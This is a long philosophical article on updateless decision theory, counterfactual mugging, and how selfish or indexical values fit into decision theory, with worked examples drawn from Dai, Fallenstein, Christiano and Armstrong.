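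In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent has seen tails, so the constant c replaces the payoffs in the heads world. Paying is then worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × c and refusing is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × c, so refusing is better by $50. An agent that updates finds refusing better by $100, which is the same difference before multiplying by p = ½. With the real payoffs in the heads world, paying is better by $4,950. One can therefore describe the agent who refuses either as giving heads a probability of zero or as no longer caring whether it gets $10,000 on heads.

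The agent who pays can also be described in two ways. She may be using her old probabilities. Or she may have updated and be certain of tails, but still care about the version of herself in the heads world, in proportion to how likely that world used to be. Heads and tails were equally likely, so she weighs a loss of $100 in the tails world against a gain of $10,000 in the heads world.

The redescribed updating agent needs a new utility function after each observation. If it had seen heads, its new function would have assigned the constant to the tails world instead. Martín Soto explains the instability of updating agents in a similar way. The agent was maximising its utility in two worlds and now does so in one, which he says is much like a change in its utility function. *Updateless Decision Theory* similarly describes the problem that UDT is meant to solve as "having conflicting desires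 over time".

If updating is a loss of concern, the loss can be partial. Wei Dai raised this possibility in reply to Fallenstein, using a counterfactual mugging with a $101 prize and a $100 payment. A fully updateless agent still pays, for an average gain of 50 cents. An agent that cares even 2% less about the heads world refuses, because it values the prize at about $99 (0.98 × $101), which is less than the payment. Dai also wondered whether a person's utility function might have two parts, an updateless part that concerns other people and a part that concerns the person themselves and changes with each observation.

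The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks that the equivalence threatens expected utility theory. The theory's independence axiom requires that someone who prefers N to P also prefers an even chance of N or M to an even chance of P or M. The usual defence is that M shouldn't matter once the coin has landed and M is no longer possible. Garrabrant objects that this assumes agents stop caring about the worlds they have ruled out, which updateless agents don't. But counterfactual mugging doesn't show that the axiom is false, because the axiom applies only when M is the same prize in both gambles. In the mugging, M is $10,000 for those who would pay and nothing for those who wouldn't.

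### "Me" and "not me"

The redescription met the question of selfishness in the discussion under *SUDT*, about the game in which a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads has landed heads. H now saves the world, but T is the better policy under the prior. Fallenstein gave a good future the same utility whichever way the coin fell. The commenter who proposed a decider indifferent to other worlds thought this had decided the matter in advance, and listed four outcomes in place of two:

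| Outcome | Utility (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| "+Me": a good future that the decider gets to enjoy | 1 |
| "−Me": a bad future that the decider has to endure | −1 |
| "+NotMe": a good future in a world he doesn't live in | 0 |
| "−NotMe": a bad future in a world he doesn't live in | 0 |

With these numbers, H is worth 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001 under the prior and T is worth −0.001, so the updateless rule itself recommends H. This led the commenter to suggest a ban on selfish or parochial terms.

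Fallenstein first took this suggestion literally and replied that values are part of the problem, not of the theory. A second reply addressed what Fallenstein took to be the commenter's real point, that perhaps people who feel drawn to H are reporting their values correctly and the mistake was to write those values down without the constants. Fallenstein had used the utilities one would naively write down, and accepted that this choice needed a defence.

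The commenter's label "NotMe", however, covers futures that a version of the decider would enjoy or endure, because on tails he is alive too and Omega never asks him anything. The commenter anticipated this objection and had the decider reply that analogues of him still aren't him. But if the decider is Anna, and she has fixed self-interest, meaning that she cares about Anna's welfare wherever Anna turns up, she would count those futures as hers. T is then worth 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998 to her, and she chooses it for selfish reasons. Someone who cares equally about everybody in the world he lives in, and about nobody elsewhere, chooses H. A ban on selfish terms would exclude Anna and admit him, so only the ban on parochial terms would do what the commenter wanted.

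In a later reply, the commenter allowed a small difference between "+NotMe" and "−NotMe" and thought the decider would still lean towards H, with some hesitation. With the other utilities as in the table, T is better once that difference exceeds about 0.002, so a decider who hesitates for this reason should probably choose T. The commenter's decider also hesitates because heads was so unlikely that he begins to wonder whether he is in a simulation run by Omega, in which case he should choose T for the sake of the world outside. This doubt is about where he is and doesn't require his values to change.

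### Caring about a world one isn't in

Fallenstein's first reason for rejecting the constants uses the idea of an "l-zombie", a conscious experience that is mathematically possible but nobody ever physically has. Suppose that Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have given everyone a green sky if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to become the sort of person who pays. In 2010 Fallenstein argued that one therefore shouldn't pay.

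Fallenstein later changed position. If the coin had landed the other way, the people who grew up under a blue sky would be l-zombies. Omega could still have worked out what they would do, without simulating them, and acted on it, so their decisions would have affected a world that didn't contain them. An l-zombie that reasoned "I am conscious, so I exist" and ignored every other world would fail to take those effects into account. Fallenstein asked what one would want in that position, and answered, "I definitely don't completely stop caring."

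This is good evidence about Fallenstein's values, and probably about those of most people who want humanity to do well. It is weaker against someone who cares only about her own future experiences, because she can answer that a world without her contains nothing she values. It also doesn't affect the algebra, which shows only that the two descriptions lead to the same acts.

An updating agent might object to the constants on simpler grounds. She can say that she would care very much about the heads world if it were real, and that she refuses to pay because it isn't. Her refusal is consistent with either a change in values or a change in belief. But if updating changes an agent's values, it must do so with every observation, so a walker who sees rain and takes an umbrella has stopped caring about the dry worlds. A change in belief is the more natural explanation, at least for the walker.

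### When the choice affects who is there to make it

Fallenstein's second reason is more technical and does limit the equivalence. The derivation assumed that the agent's choice doesn't affect p, the chance of making the observation at all. If it does, the formula becomes

V(a) = c + p(a) × [m(a) − c]

and c no longer drops out.

Fallenstein's example is an agent that Omega creates only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. In a less strict version, suppose an agent that would press has a 90% chance of being created, and one that wouldn't has a 30% chance. Existing gives the agent a utility of 12, and pressing reduces that by 2. An agent that updates on being alive compares 10 with 12 and doesn't press. The redescribed agent values pressing at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × c and not pressing at 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × c, so it presses exactly when c is below 9. The constant c is now the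 utility of never having existed. People may well have views about that, but nothing in the ordinary theory of updating corresponds to it, and Fallenstein found it odd that a way of representing updating should need such a number.

One could patch the redescription by giving the constant only to worlds where the agent wouldn't make the observation under any policy. Fallenstein thought this ad hoc, because the answer would then depend on which acts were on the list.

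Even where p stays fixed, the redescribed values can be very strange. In another of Fallenstein's cases, humanity either flourishes or dies out, with equal probability. Omega gives the agent a button if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that the agent would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that the agent would not. Pressing the button does nothing except hurt the agent a little. Suppose humanity's survival adds 1,000,000 to the agent's utility, the harm subtracts 1, and Omega's predictions are 99% accurate.

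| How the agent reckons | Pressing | Not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on having the button, given its choice | 989,999 | 10,000 |
| Keeps the prior, counts worlds without the button as 0 | 494,999.5 | 5,000 |
| Keeps the prior and its ordinary values | 499,999.5 | 500,000 |

The chance of getting the button is one half either way, so the first two rows agree, as the derivation requires, and pressing comes out ahead in both. Yet pressing doesn't affect whether humanity survives, only whether the agent is the one holding a button if humanity does survive. One reader thought pressing was right for the same reason as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that committing to one box beforehand causes the box to be filled, but committing to press doesn't save anyone.

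The case counts less against updating in general than Fallenstein suggests. A causal decision theorist who updates won't press either, because pressing doesn't cause anyone's survival. But the case does show that the second row expresses an agent's real values only if the agent is indifferent to a version of itself that was identical until five seconds ago and then didn't receive a button. Fallenstein calls such an agent "super-selfish" and doubts that anyone is like that. Selfish people generally care what happens to them whether or not they receive a button.

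### The word "selfish"

Dai had already tied updating to selfishness in *Where do selfish values come from?* Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, suspected in a comment that Dai was using "selfish" to mean "not updateless". Dai replied that he meant the word in its usual sense, and that not being updateless might explain how people come to be selfish. A person might start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anybody who hasn't made the same one. After enough observations, he would care only about himself.

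Nesov said he was confused again, since the two senses seemed to him to differ only over whether one cares about counterfactual versions of the same individual. However, Dai's explanation and the updating in the derivation differ by more than this. When Anna sees tails and updates, she discards the heads world and everyone in it, but Ben, who is in the tails world with her, counts for as much as he did before. To become selfish by Dai's route, she must also discard Ben on learning that she is Anna, although he is as real as ever. Updating on how a coin fell won't make her selfish, however often she does it.

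Dai then asked what someone should do on discovering that their values had shrunk in this way. An agent that judges by its present values would freeze them to prevent further change. A person might instead decide that the changes were mistakes and rewind them. Dai observed that someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. Of these arguments, this comes closest to deriving altruism from updatelessness, but it works only because Dai's imagined person cared about everyone to begin with. If Anna's original utility function was a(E), her own welfare in every history, rewinding returns her to a(E). Dai drew no conclusion about whether to freeze or rewind, and said that selfishness might pose as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

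### Christiano's bell

Paul Christiano has given the fullest statement of the view that updating changes what one cares about. He begins with a creature that pursues its goals rationally but gets new goals every midnight. On Monday it wants art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants joy and happiness. On Monday it would like to prevent the change, but on Tuesday it has no special reason to continue Monday's projects. Christiano thinks humans are somewhat like this.

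Christiano supposes that at 7 a.m. he thinks a bell is 50% likely to ring at 8. He doesn't mind whether he stubs his toe in the world where it rings or the one where it doesn't. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather stub it in the silent world. The natural reply is that only his beliefs have changed, so he changes the example. Now someone copies him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Before the copying, he knows that both copies will be real and cares about both. Once a copy hears the bell, it cares mainly about itself. One can insist that he cared about "the real me" all along, but then the meaning of that phrase has changed, and Christiano thinks the difference between this and a change in what he cares about is only verbal.

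The copying case is convincing because the copy who hears the bell learns nothing about which worlds exist. He learns which of two real people he is, as in Dai's account of selfishness. It is less clear that the copying example settles the single-city case, where the person learns which of two possible worlds is real. Someone who attributes the shift there to a change in belief can still do so.

Christiano applies the idea to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $10,000 in the big one if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the small box no matter what she saw in the big one. An agent who sees an empty big box and wants money only for her own future can get $1,000 or nothing, so she takes the small box. Before looking, she would have paid to prevent herself from doing this, and an evidential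 decision theorist could have prevented it by keeping her eyes shut. Christiano argues that looking changed her preferences. She used to care about all her possible selves in proportion to their probability, and now she doesn't care about the ones who see a full box.

A commenter pointed out that the selves who see a full box aren't any better off if she leaves the small one. They get their $10,000 anyway, and her restraint only makes it more likely that they exist. The constant matters here because her choice changes the probability of the worlds with a full box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the large box has a 1% chance of being empty if she leaves the small box and a 99% chance if she takes it. An agent that is merely indifferent between the worlds with a full box still has to assign them a value, c, and it will leave the small box if c is above about $1,010. Saying that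 she no longer cares about those selves is therefore too vague to predict what she does.

Christiano separates his selfish preferences from his altruistic ones. In the case of the two cities, he would give up $1, before or after hearing the bell, so that his copy could have $2 for a good cause, since the copy would spend it just as well. In the case of a single city, he thinks some people go on caring about the happiness of people in the world that didn't come about and others don't, and he sees nothing irrational in either. He says his own altruism is roughly stable, partly because he isn't certain that this world is the real one. He is tentatively comfortable with UDT and no longer finds updating very plausible as a fundamental principle of choice, but he doesn't think wanting stable values is much of an argument for leaving the small box.

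Dai asked Christiano whether he would alter his brain, if he could, so that his future copies kept caring about one another. Christiano said he would if it took little sacrifice. He said that if his preferences were going to turn into either A or B at random, he would give something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of both.

### Counterfactual selves and other people

Some agents pay Omega without caring about the heads world. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) lists intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds as one of four reasons for doing what UDT recommends. An agent may instead have committed itself in advance to whatever policy looked best at the time. It may suspect that it is a simulation whose choice decides the real agent's prize, although this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Omega is honest. Or it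 may have rejected the other decision theories because they give bad results in other problems. If the agent pays because of a prior commitment or because it suspects it is a simulation, its utility function might include only its own bank balance in the world it takes to be real.

An agent that pays out of concern for the heads world may be concerned for itself there or for someone else. Which worlds count is a separate question from whose welfare counts, and all four agents from the earlier table can be described as updateless agents that answer these two questions differently. Suppose that the $10,000 on heads would go to Ben instead of Anna. If Anna cares only about herself, in every world, she refuses to pay, because a policy of paying now costs her $50 on average and brings her nothing. An updateless altruist who values Ben's dollars as her own still pays, because the policy is worth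 4,950 to her.

Someone could answer that the Anna who gets the money on heads is another person, so selfish Anna's $100 is a gift to somebody else. DiGiovanni's time-slice view, on which a person isn't in principle a single decision-maker across time, makes this easier to believe, since a self in another world is surely no closer than a self in another year. But then the money Anna puts into her pension is also a gift to somebody else, and she would be an altruist only towards her other selves.

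## Self-interest among copies of the same agent

Anna can leave open whether the self who would have collected $10,000 is really her, because the two never compete for anything, but copies who live in the same world can. A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* said that counterfactual mugging seemed to have no right answer, and asked whether it was the only objection to agents that care only about their own experiences. Wei Dai then turned to a case in which copies share a world.

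Suppose Anna is an egoist of this kind and someone is about to copy her. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, Anna thinks she is equally likely to become either copy. A plan to take the 1 unit is therefore worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to her, and a plan to give the other copy 2 units is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so she wants the chooser to give. But after the copying, the chooser compares 1 unit for itself with none and takes the 1. Anna can predict this, so if she could alter herself before the copying, she would become some other kind of agent.

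Even an EDT copy takes the unit, because only one copy chooses and there is no second decision for its choice to be correlated with. If both copies faced the same choice, each would end up with 2 units if both gave and 1 if both took. An EDT copy could then give for selfish reasons, because it would expect the other to do the same.

The chooser can defend taking the unit on the grounds that Anna made no binding commitment and that taking it is best by the chooser's current values. Dai's example doesn't refute this defence, but it shows that Anna's egoism isn't reflectively consistent, since by her own standards she has a reason to get rid of it.

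### No place for "me"

An updateless agent can't have Anna's kind of egoism, because its utility function U takes only a complete history as input. In his 2023 list of open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that updateless decision theory rules out indexical values through the "type signature" of its utility function, a programming term for the kinds of input a function accepts and the kind of output it returns.

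Suppose copy 1 can either take 1 unit, leaving copy 2 with nothing, or give 2 units to copy 2 and get nothing itself. Call the resulting histories T and G. If each copy wants the best for "me", copy 1 prefers T and copy 2 prefers G. No single utility function U over histories can represent both preferences, because U(T) would have to be both greater and less than U(G). Describing the histories in more detail won't help, because T already includes every fact about both copies, down to the room each is in and what each is thinking. It can't include which of them is "I", because the answer is different for each copy.

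One could give the utility function a second input, the copy that is choosing, and write U(E, 1) and U(E, 2). This captures indexical self-interest exactly, but an updateless agent can't use it. The agent picks a policy without taking account of any observation, including the one that shows which copy it is, so it can't tell whether to enter 1 or 2. If it waits until it knows, an observation has changed what it wants. If it averages the two functions, it again has a single fixed function, but that function gives equal weight to both copies whichever of them is choosing.

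The weights don't have to be equal. When someone suggested that functional decision theory amounts to valuing all of one's copies equally, Dai replied that an updateless agent may value some copies more than others, as long as the weights are fixed for all time and don't depend on what it observes. Suppose Anna's utility function gives copy 1's pleasure a weight of 0.7 and copy 2's a weight of 0.3:

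| Who has the choice | Value of taking 1 unit | Value of giving 2 units | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | Takes |
| Copy 2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | Gives |

Both copies give copy 1 more weight than copy 2. Anna would have approved of both choices before the copying, so neither she nor the copies want to change the utility function. At these stakes, a copy keeps the unit for itself only if the function gives it a weight above ⅔. If the copies had indexical self-interest, each would put all the weight on itself, so the weights would depend on which copy was choosing.

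A reader of Dai's 2023 list proposed a fixed function that always favours the original, so that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy serves the original's interests. For the original, this is close to what people mean by selfishness, but the copy would have to put someone else first. The proposal also requires an original. If a machine took Anna apart and built two new Annas from the record, it isn't clear which of them would count as the original.

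### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's three designs for a selfish agent differ in where its self-concern comes from, and the copying example separates them:

| Design | What its utility depends on | Does the chooser do what Anna wanted? | Reflectively consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | The agent's own perceptions | No, it takes the unit | No |
| Fixed | The whole history, with a description of one individual built in from the start | Yes | Yes |
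| Shrinking | The whole history, but each observation removes anyone who hasn't made it too | No, it takes the unit | No |

A perception-based agent can't value the other copy's pleasure, because it never perceives that pleasure. Dai's model for this design is AIXI, but some of his readers doubted that the charge of inconsistency applies to AIXI. AIXI assumes that a computable program generates its world, but AIXI isn't computable, so it can't find itself or a copy of itself in any world it considers. Dai answered with a simpler agent that considers only two environments for counterfactual mugging, one for each side of the coin. That agent updates on tails and refuses to pay, so the charge applies to it, though AIXI may be unable to represent the problem.

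With the fixed design, the chooser acts as Anna would have wanted, and the choice depends on whom the built-in description fits. If it fits both copies, the chooser gives, because it is better for one Anna to get 2 units than for another to get 1. If it includes something only the original has, such as an unbroken bodily history, the original takes the unit and the copy gives.

With the shrinking design, Anna cares only about her own future selves by the morning of the copying, and these still include both copies. When copy 1 sees the number on its door, it stops caring about copy 2.

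Newborn humans don't fit the fixed design, so Dai suggests that people may have one of the other two designs, or may have started with one and since converted themselves to the fixed design.

### Freezing or rewinding

An agent that judges by its current values will freeze them if it can, but the result depends on when. If Anna freezes her values on the morning of the copying, she keeps caring about both copies, and the chooser gives. If copy 1 freezes its values after seeing its door number, it will care only about copy 1, and it takes the unit. Both are reflectively consistent from then on. Reflective consistency therefore doesn't settle how selfish an agent should be, and it would preserve whatever the agent happened to value when it first became able to edit itself.

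Dai thinks humans don't work like this. People have no built-in decision theory for judging decision theories, and instead use something Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy". Copy 1 could therefore decide to rewind its values instead. If it rewinds them to the morning of the copying, it gives copy 2 the 2 units. If it rewinds them all the way, it also loses its special concern for Anna. It would need a reason to stop somewhere in between, and liking the values it had then can't be that reason if it is trying to correct its likes.

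Dai mentions a third possibility, which is to keep the inconsistent way of deciding because one values having a decision theory that isn't too alien. This isn't absurd, but before the copying, Anna's prospects are worth only 0.5 if she stays as she is, compared with 1 if she changes. In 2024 Dai said that his position on these options was still much the same as when he wrote the post.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

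Armstrong tries to define self-interest as a utility function over whole worlds, so that an updateless agent could be self-interested. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses the probability that an outsider would give each world, the agents' utility functions, and what he calls linkings between their decisions. It doesn't use any probability of being one copy or another.

A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will choose alike". It is self-confirming if their believing it makes it true. For two identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming but "we will choose differently" is not, because they choose alike even if they believe they won't. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and maximises expected utility on that assumption. Armstrong points out that CDT can be seen as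 relying on a self-confirming linking too, roughly that the other agent will choose as if the decisions were independent.

Agents don't have to be identical to count on deciding alike. Suppose two agents serve the same cause and are offered the coupon from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which pays £1 if a fair coin fell tails. Each has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. The agents can count on deciding alike if the price is below about 67 pence or above about 72. Between those prices, believing that they will decide alike could lead an agent that likes the colour to buy while the other refuses. The belief isn't self-confirming, so they can't adopt it, and neither buys. When agents differ in ways that affect who gains, they also need a fair way to divide the gains. ADT doesn't provide one, and Armstrong doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision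 theory.

The clearest setting for selfish agents is a variant of Sleeping Beauty from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine called the incubator creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, in separate but identical rooms. The two people have no shared past and may feel no loyalty to each other. Everyone the machine creates can buy a coupon at price x.

To say what a selfish person wants here, Armstrong gives the two possible people names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, though they are otherwise identical. On heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. The table gives the value to Beauty of a policy on which everyone who exists buys:

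| Kind of agent | Only Beauty exists (¼) | Only Snow White exists (¼) | Both exist (½) | Expected value | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-driven | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Total altruist | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Average altruist | −x | −x | 1 − x | ½ − x | £1/2 |
| "Physically" selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | ½ − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| "Psychologically" selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | ½ − x | £1/2 |

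The average altruist in the table averages only over the copies. If both women exist, neither kind of selfish Beauty cares what Snow White gains or loses. The two kinds differ about the world where Snow White exists and Beauty doesn't. A physically selfish Beauty regards Snow White as a stranger and doesn't mind her losing x. A psychologically selfish Beauty values Snow White in that world as she would value herself, because Snow White has the same mind.

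The labels come from two theories of personal identity, one based on the continuity of the body and the other on the continuity of memory and character. If a teleporter scanned people, built a replica somewhere else and destroyed the original, a psychologically selfish person would use it willingly, but a physically selfish one might refuse. Armstrong thinks that people should start from their preferences and work out a useful concept of identity from those, and he doesn't try to settle which theory is right.

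The physically selfish agent's expected value is exactly half the total altruist's, so both break even at the same price. The halving matters for an agent with mixed motives. An agent whose utility is half total altruism and half psychological selfishness will pay up to 60 pence. If physical selfishness replaces the total altruism, the limit falls to about 57 pence.

For the cause-driven agent and the altruists, Armstrong derives the prices from what an earlier Beauty would have chosen for her later selves, who share her goals. Where there was no earlier Beauty, as with the incubator, he argues that adding one shouldn't change the decision. Selfish copies have different goals, so he needs a further principle for them: if two situations have the same set-up, the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both. The psychologically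 selfish agent's payoffs match the average altruist's, so their prices must match too. A causal decision theorist could object that this lets a copy count decisions she doesn't cause. Armstrong replies that the principle can be seen as a deal all selfish agents would like everyone to follow.

The coupons don't put the copies in conflict. Each buys her own and loses nothing when the other buys, so the same price is best under both Beauty's utility function and Snow White's. The best choice under each function differs when one copy can gain from the other's loss. In Dai's example, Beauty would take the 1 unit if she had the choice, but would want Snow White to give if Snow White had the choice. Armstrong has therefore written down what each named copy wants without finding a function they could share, so a copy that doesn't know its own name doesn't know which function to apply.

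### Objections to paying only half

In an earlier version of ADT, Armstrong had every selfish agent pay at most half. Dai asked what a selfish person in the incubator should do if she learns that she is in Room 1, the room that is occupied on either result, and can buy a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Armstrong worked out the answer. Before learning her room, she values a plan of buying if she is in Room 1 at

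½ × (1 − x) − ½ × ½ × x

because on tails she has only an even chance of being the one in Room 1. This is positive up to 67 pence. After learning that she is in Room 1, she values the purchase at ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, and will pay only 50. He explained that the news changes her preferences as well as her information. On tails she used to care about the average of the two people she might be, and now she cares about one of them. If she goes back on her plan, someone may be able to exploit her.

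Dai then tried an example without any copying. An experimenter takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if she averages the payoff over everyone who might be her, meaning everyone who heard "heads", she will pay only up to 50 cents. At a ticket price of x dollars, those people gain an average of 1 − x on heads, and the one misinformed person loses x on tails.

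Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives 99 cents, and that anyone who restricts the average to those who heard "heads" must allow for how much more likely people are to hear it if the coin fell heads. Dai thought the problem was more fundamental, because an agent that restricts the average in this way changes its odds only when evidence rules a world out completely. If the universe is infinite and everything possible happens somewhere, no evidence ever does that, so the agent never changes its odds.

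A physically selfish agent avoids both objections. Her selfishness is fixed self-interest, extended to worlds where she may not exist. In the incubator, Beauty is in Room 1 in two worlds, "heads, and only Beauty exists" and "tails, and Beauty gets Room 1", each with a prior probability of ¼. She will therefore pay up to 50 pence for the heads ticket, whether she makes her plan before or after learning her room. Among the 100 people, she expects to hear "heads" 99% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it isn't. At price x, her policy of buying is worth ½ × 0.99 × (1 − x) − ½ × 0.01 × x, so she will pay up to 99 cents.

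### The gnomes

A LessWrong user called Beluga made the argument that changed Armstrong's mind. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga imagines a gnome placed in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. If a human appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that human's goals and advises on the coupon.

The gnome could be in either cell and the coin could land either way, so there are four equally likely cases. If the coin lands heads and the gnome is in the second cell, nobody appears. Somebody appears in the other three cases, two of which are tails. The gnome exists in all four cases, so seeing somebody appear is ordinary evidence for tails, and the gnome should advise a selfish human to pay up to ⅔. Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

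The same gnome gives bad advice to altruists. It tells a total altruist to pay up to 80 pence, which repeats the double counting in Psy-Kosh's problem. Another user, lackofcheese, traced the mistake to the gnome in the empty cell. If the gnomes had shared the altruist's goals from the start, each would value a policy of buying at

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

where the first term is for the case in which the gnome's own cell is empty and the human next door loses x. A gnome that adopts goals only when somebody appears leaves that term out and gets 1 − 5x/4, which is positive up to 80 pence. If the humans are selfish, the term is zero anyway, because a human who never appears has no stake in what happens next door. The gnome's advice is therefore right for them.

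Beluga noted that this answer has an awkward consequence. Suppose two theories of the universe are equally likely beforehand, but any particular person is a million times more likely to exist under the theory with the larger universe. A physically selfish person should then bet on the larger universe at odds of a million to one, without any astronomical evidence. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" reasons like this, and many people take the thought experiment as a reason to reject SIA. Beluga didn't find the objection very strong.

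### A buyer who learns his name

Armstrong accepted the argument for ⅔ but noticed that it depends on telling the two people apart. He renamed them Jack and Roger. If Jack can say "I don't care about worlds without Jack", he pays up to ⅔. If the two are exactly alike, he might instead say that he sees no difference between a world where he is alone and one where a perfect copy of him is alone, and then he pays up to ½. Armstrong concluded that both attitudes are selfish, in different ways.

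Lackofcheese then raised a difficulty for someone who will pay up to 50 pence because he averages over the people he might be. If he learns that he is Jack, the world with only Roger is ruled out. The world with only Jack has a prior probability of ¼ and the world with both has ½, so he will now pay up to 67 pence. The same happens if he learns that he is Roger. Before he learns his name, he turns down a coupon at 55 pence, even though he knows he would want it under either name.

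Armstrong replied that this buyer doesn't have a utility function over worlds. The buyer gives an even chance of the two heads worlds more weight than the average of the weights he gives them separately, which mixes up utility and probability. Lackofcheese agreed that the rule was at fault, but considered it a natural way to be selfish and so thought it was worth showing that the rule causes problems.

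The psychologically selfish agent in Armstrong's table has a fixed utility function, and learning that he is Jack doesn't change it. The price he will pay depends on whether he and Roger still choose alike once they know their names. If they do, a policy of buying also costs Roger x in the world where only Roger exists. Jack counts that loss as his own, so he still pays at most 50 pence. If their choices are no longer correlated, Jack's purchase doesn't affect that world, and he will pay up to 67 pence. He is consistent in the first case, but it is odd for a selfish man to turn down a good bet for the sake of a Roger who exists only if Jack doesn't.

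### Whether either definition is ordinary selfishness

Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a single concept that the definitions could capture. A typical selfish person expects his future selves to form one continuous, slowly changing line, and wants them to be happy. This determines what he wants in worlds where nobody copies him, but not in worlds where someone does. The physical and psychological definitions agree about worlds without copying and extend the idea differently to worlds with it. Armstrong compares "selfish agent" to "featherless biped", a partial description that people mistake for a complete one.

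One commenter thought Armstrong had moved too quickly, because two definitions can agree on all the familiar cases without being equally natural extensions of them. Early humans who agreed that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds might argue about whether a penguin is one, for example, but one side could still be right. Lackofcheese found the psychological definition especially strange, since under it a person values whoever most resembles him, but only in worlds where he himself is missing. It also gives no answer if two people resemble him equally. Armstrong said that he was describing a possible set of values, which nobody is obliged to have, and likened it to Robert Nozick's view that a person continues as whoever is their closest continuer.

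Armstrong also thinks that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents that can change their own definition of it will want to do so. For example, if someone duplicates a causal agent that values its own future selves but no other copies, the resulting copies will be rivals. The original agent would prefer them to cooperate, so it wants them to have different values from its own. Armstrong considers this a defect by the agent's own standards, which it could avoid by valuing all its copies equally. The argument doesn't work against someone who cares only about the present moment and not about any later self. Such a person probably won't live long, but that isn't a defect by their own standards.

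### People with indexical values

Humans do seem to care about "me", and this can be explained without a built-in description of the self. Armstrong's evolutionary explanation is that a gene does better if its carrier looks after the body the gene is in, and a person's present choices affect that body's future far more than they affect a twin's. Until now, each person has also had only one line of future selves, with the same body and the same memories, so there was no selection pressure to separate physical selfishness from psychological selfishness. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* pointed to child development. Infants form a general concept of a person, apply it to themselves and to others, and learn concern for both. They feel other people's emotions less strongly than their own, so they learn more concern for themselves.

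Neither explanation shows whether people should keep such values. The question rarely comes up in everyday life, because people nearly always know who they are and nobody has a copy.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this as an open problem. He puts "solves" in quotation marks when he says UDT solves it, because the theory assumes that agents don't have indexical values. He doesn't think people should fall back on CDT either, because anyone who could modify themselves would have a reason to give up both CDT and their indexical values. A reader pointed out that giving up indexical values wouldn't be enough, since an agent with fixed values still isn't reflectively consistent if it updates.

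Another reader compared indexical values to hyperbolic discounting. In both cases, versions of one person, at different times or side by side, disagree about what to do. The disagreement may well describe human psychology correctly, but the reader thinks a rational person should be able to negotiate a settlement between the versions. That seems feasible for Anna on the morning of the copying, when she still cares about both copies and can permanently fix their weights. The updateless rule doesn't determine those weights, because it takes the utility function as given. If she doesn't fix them that morning, copy 1 will have no reason, by its own values, to accept equal weights, just as it has none to give away its unit of pleasure.

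## When a selfish updateless agent acts as an altruist would

Copies that don't know which copy they are don't yet have conflicting interests. Stuart Armstrong remarked that UDT then forces selfish agents to behave just as copy-altruists do. Wei Dai's copying example shows why. Before the copying, selfish Anna valued a plan to give the other copy 2 units of pleasure at 1, and a plan to take 1 unit for herself at 0.5. A copy-altruist, who adds up both copies' pleasure, values the plans at 2 and 1. These figures are twice Anna's, so both agents rank the plans in the same order.

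When the time comes to choose, the two agents give for different reasons. The copy-altruist still cares about the other copy's pleasure. The selfish agent can no longer gain anything by giving, and does so only because she follows a rule of sticking to the earlier plan.

### A coin that assigns the roles

Agents who aren't copies can behave in the same way. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Anna or Ben receives $100, and whoever gets it can give any part of it to the other. They will never meet, but they reason alike, so Ben would do whatever Anna would do with the money. Each cares only about their own money and values an amount at its square root, so $100 is worth 10 and $50 about 7.07. The second $50 therefore adds much less value than the first.

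If both plan to give g dollars, the plan is worth this much to Anna before the toss:

½ × √(100 − g) + ½ × √g

Giving half is worth 7.07, compared with 5 for keeping everything, and no other amount does better. So if a selfish updateless Anna wins the coin flip, she gives Ben $50.

An altruist who adds Ben's welfare to her own maximises √(100 − g) + √g, whichever of them has the money. This is double the selfish Anna's sum, so she also gives $50, and someone who saw only the transfer couldn't tell which Anna made it.

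A selfish Anna who updates on having the $100 would get a utility of 10 from keeping it all and 7.07 from splitting it, so she keeps it. Following EDT doesn't change this, just as it doesn't lead her to pay when Omega asks for $100. If the two could have met before the toss, they could have signed an agreement to split the money, which most people would call insurance rather than kindness.

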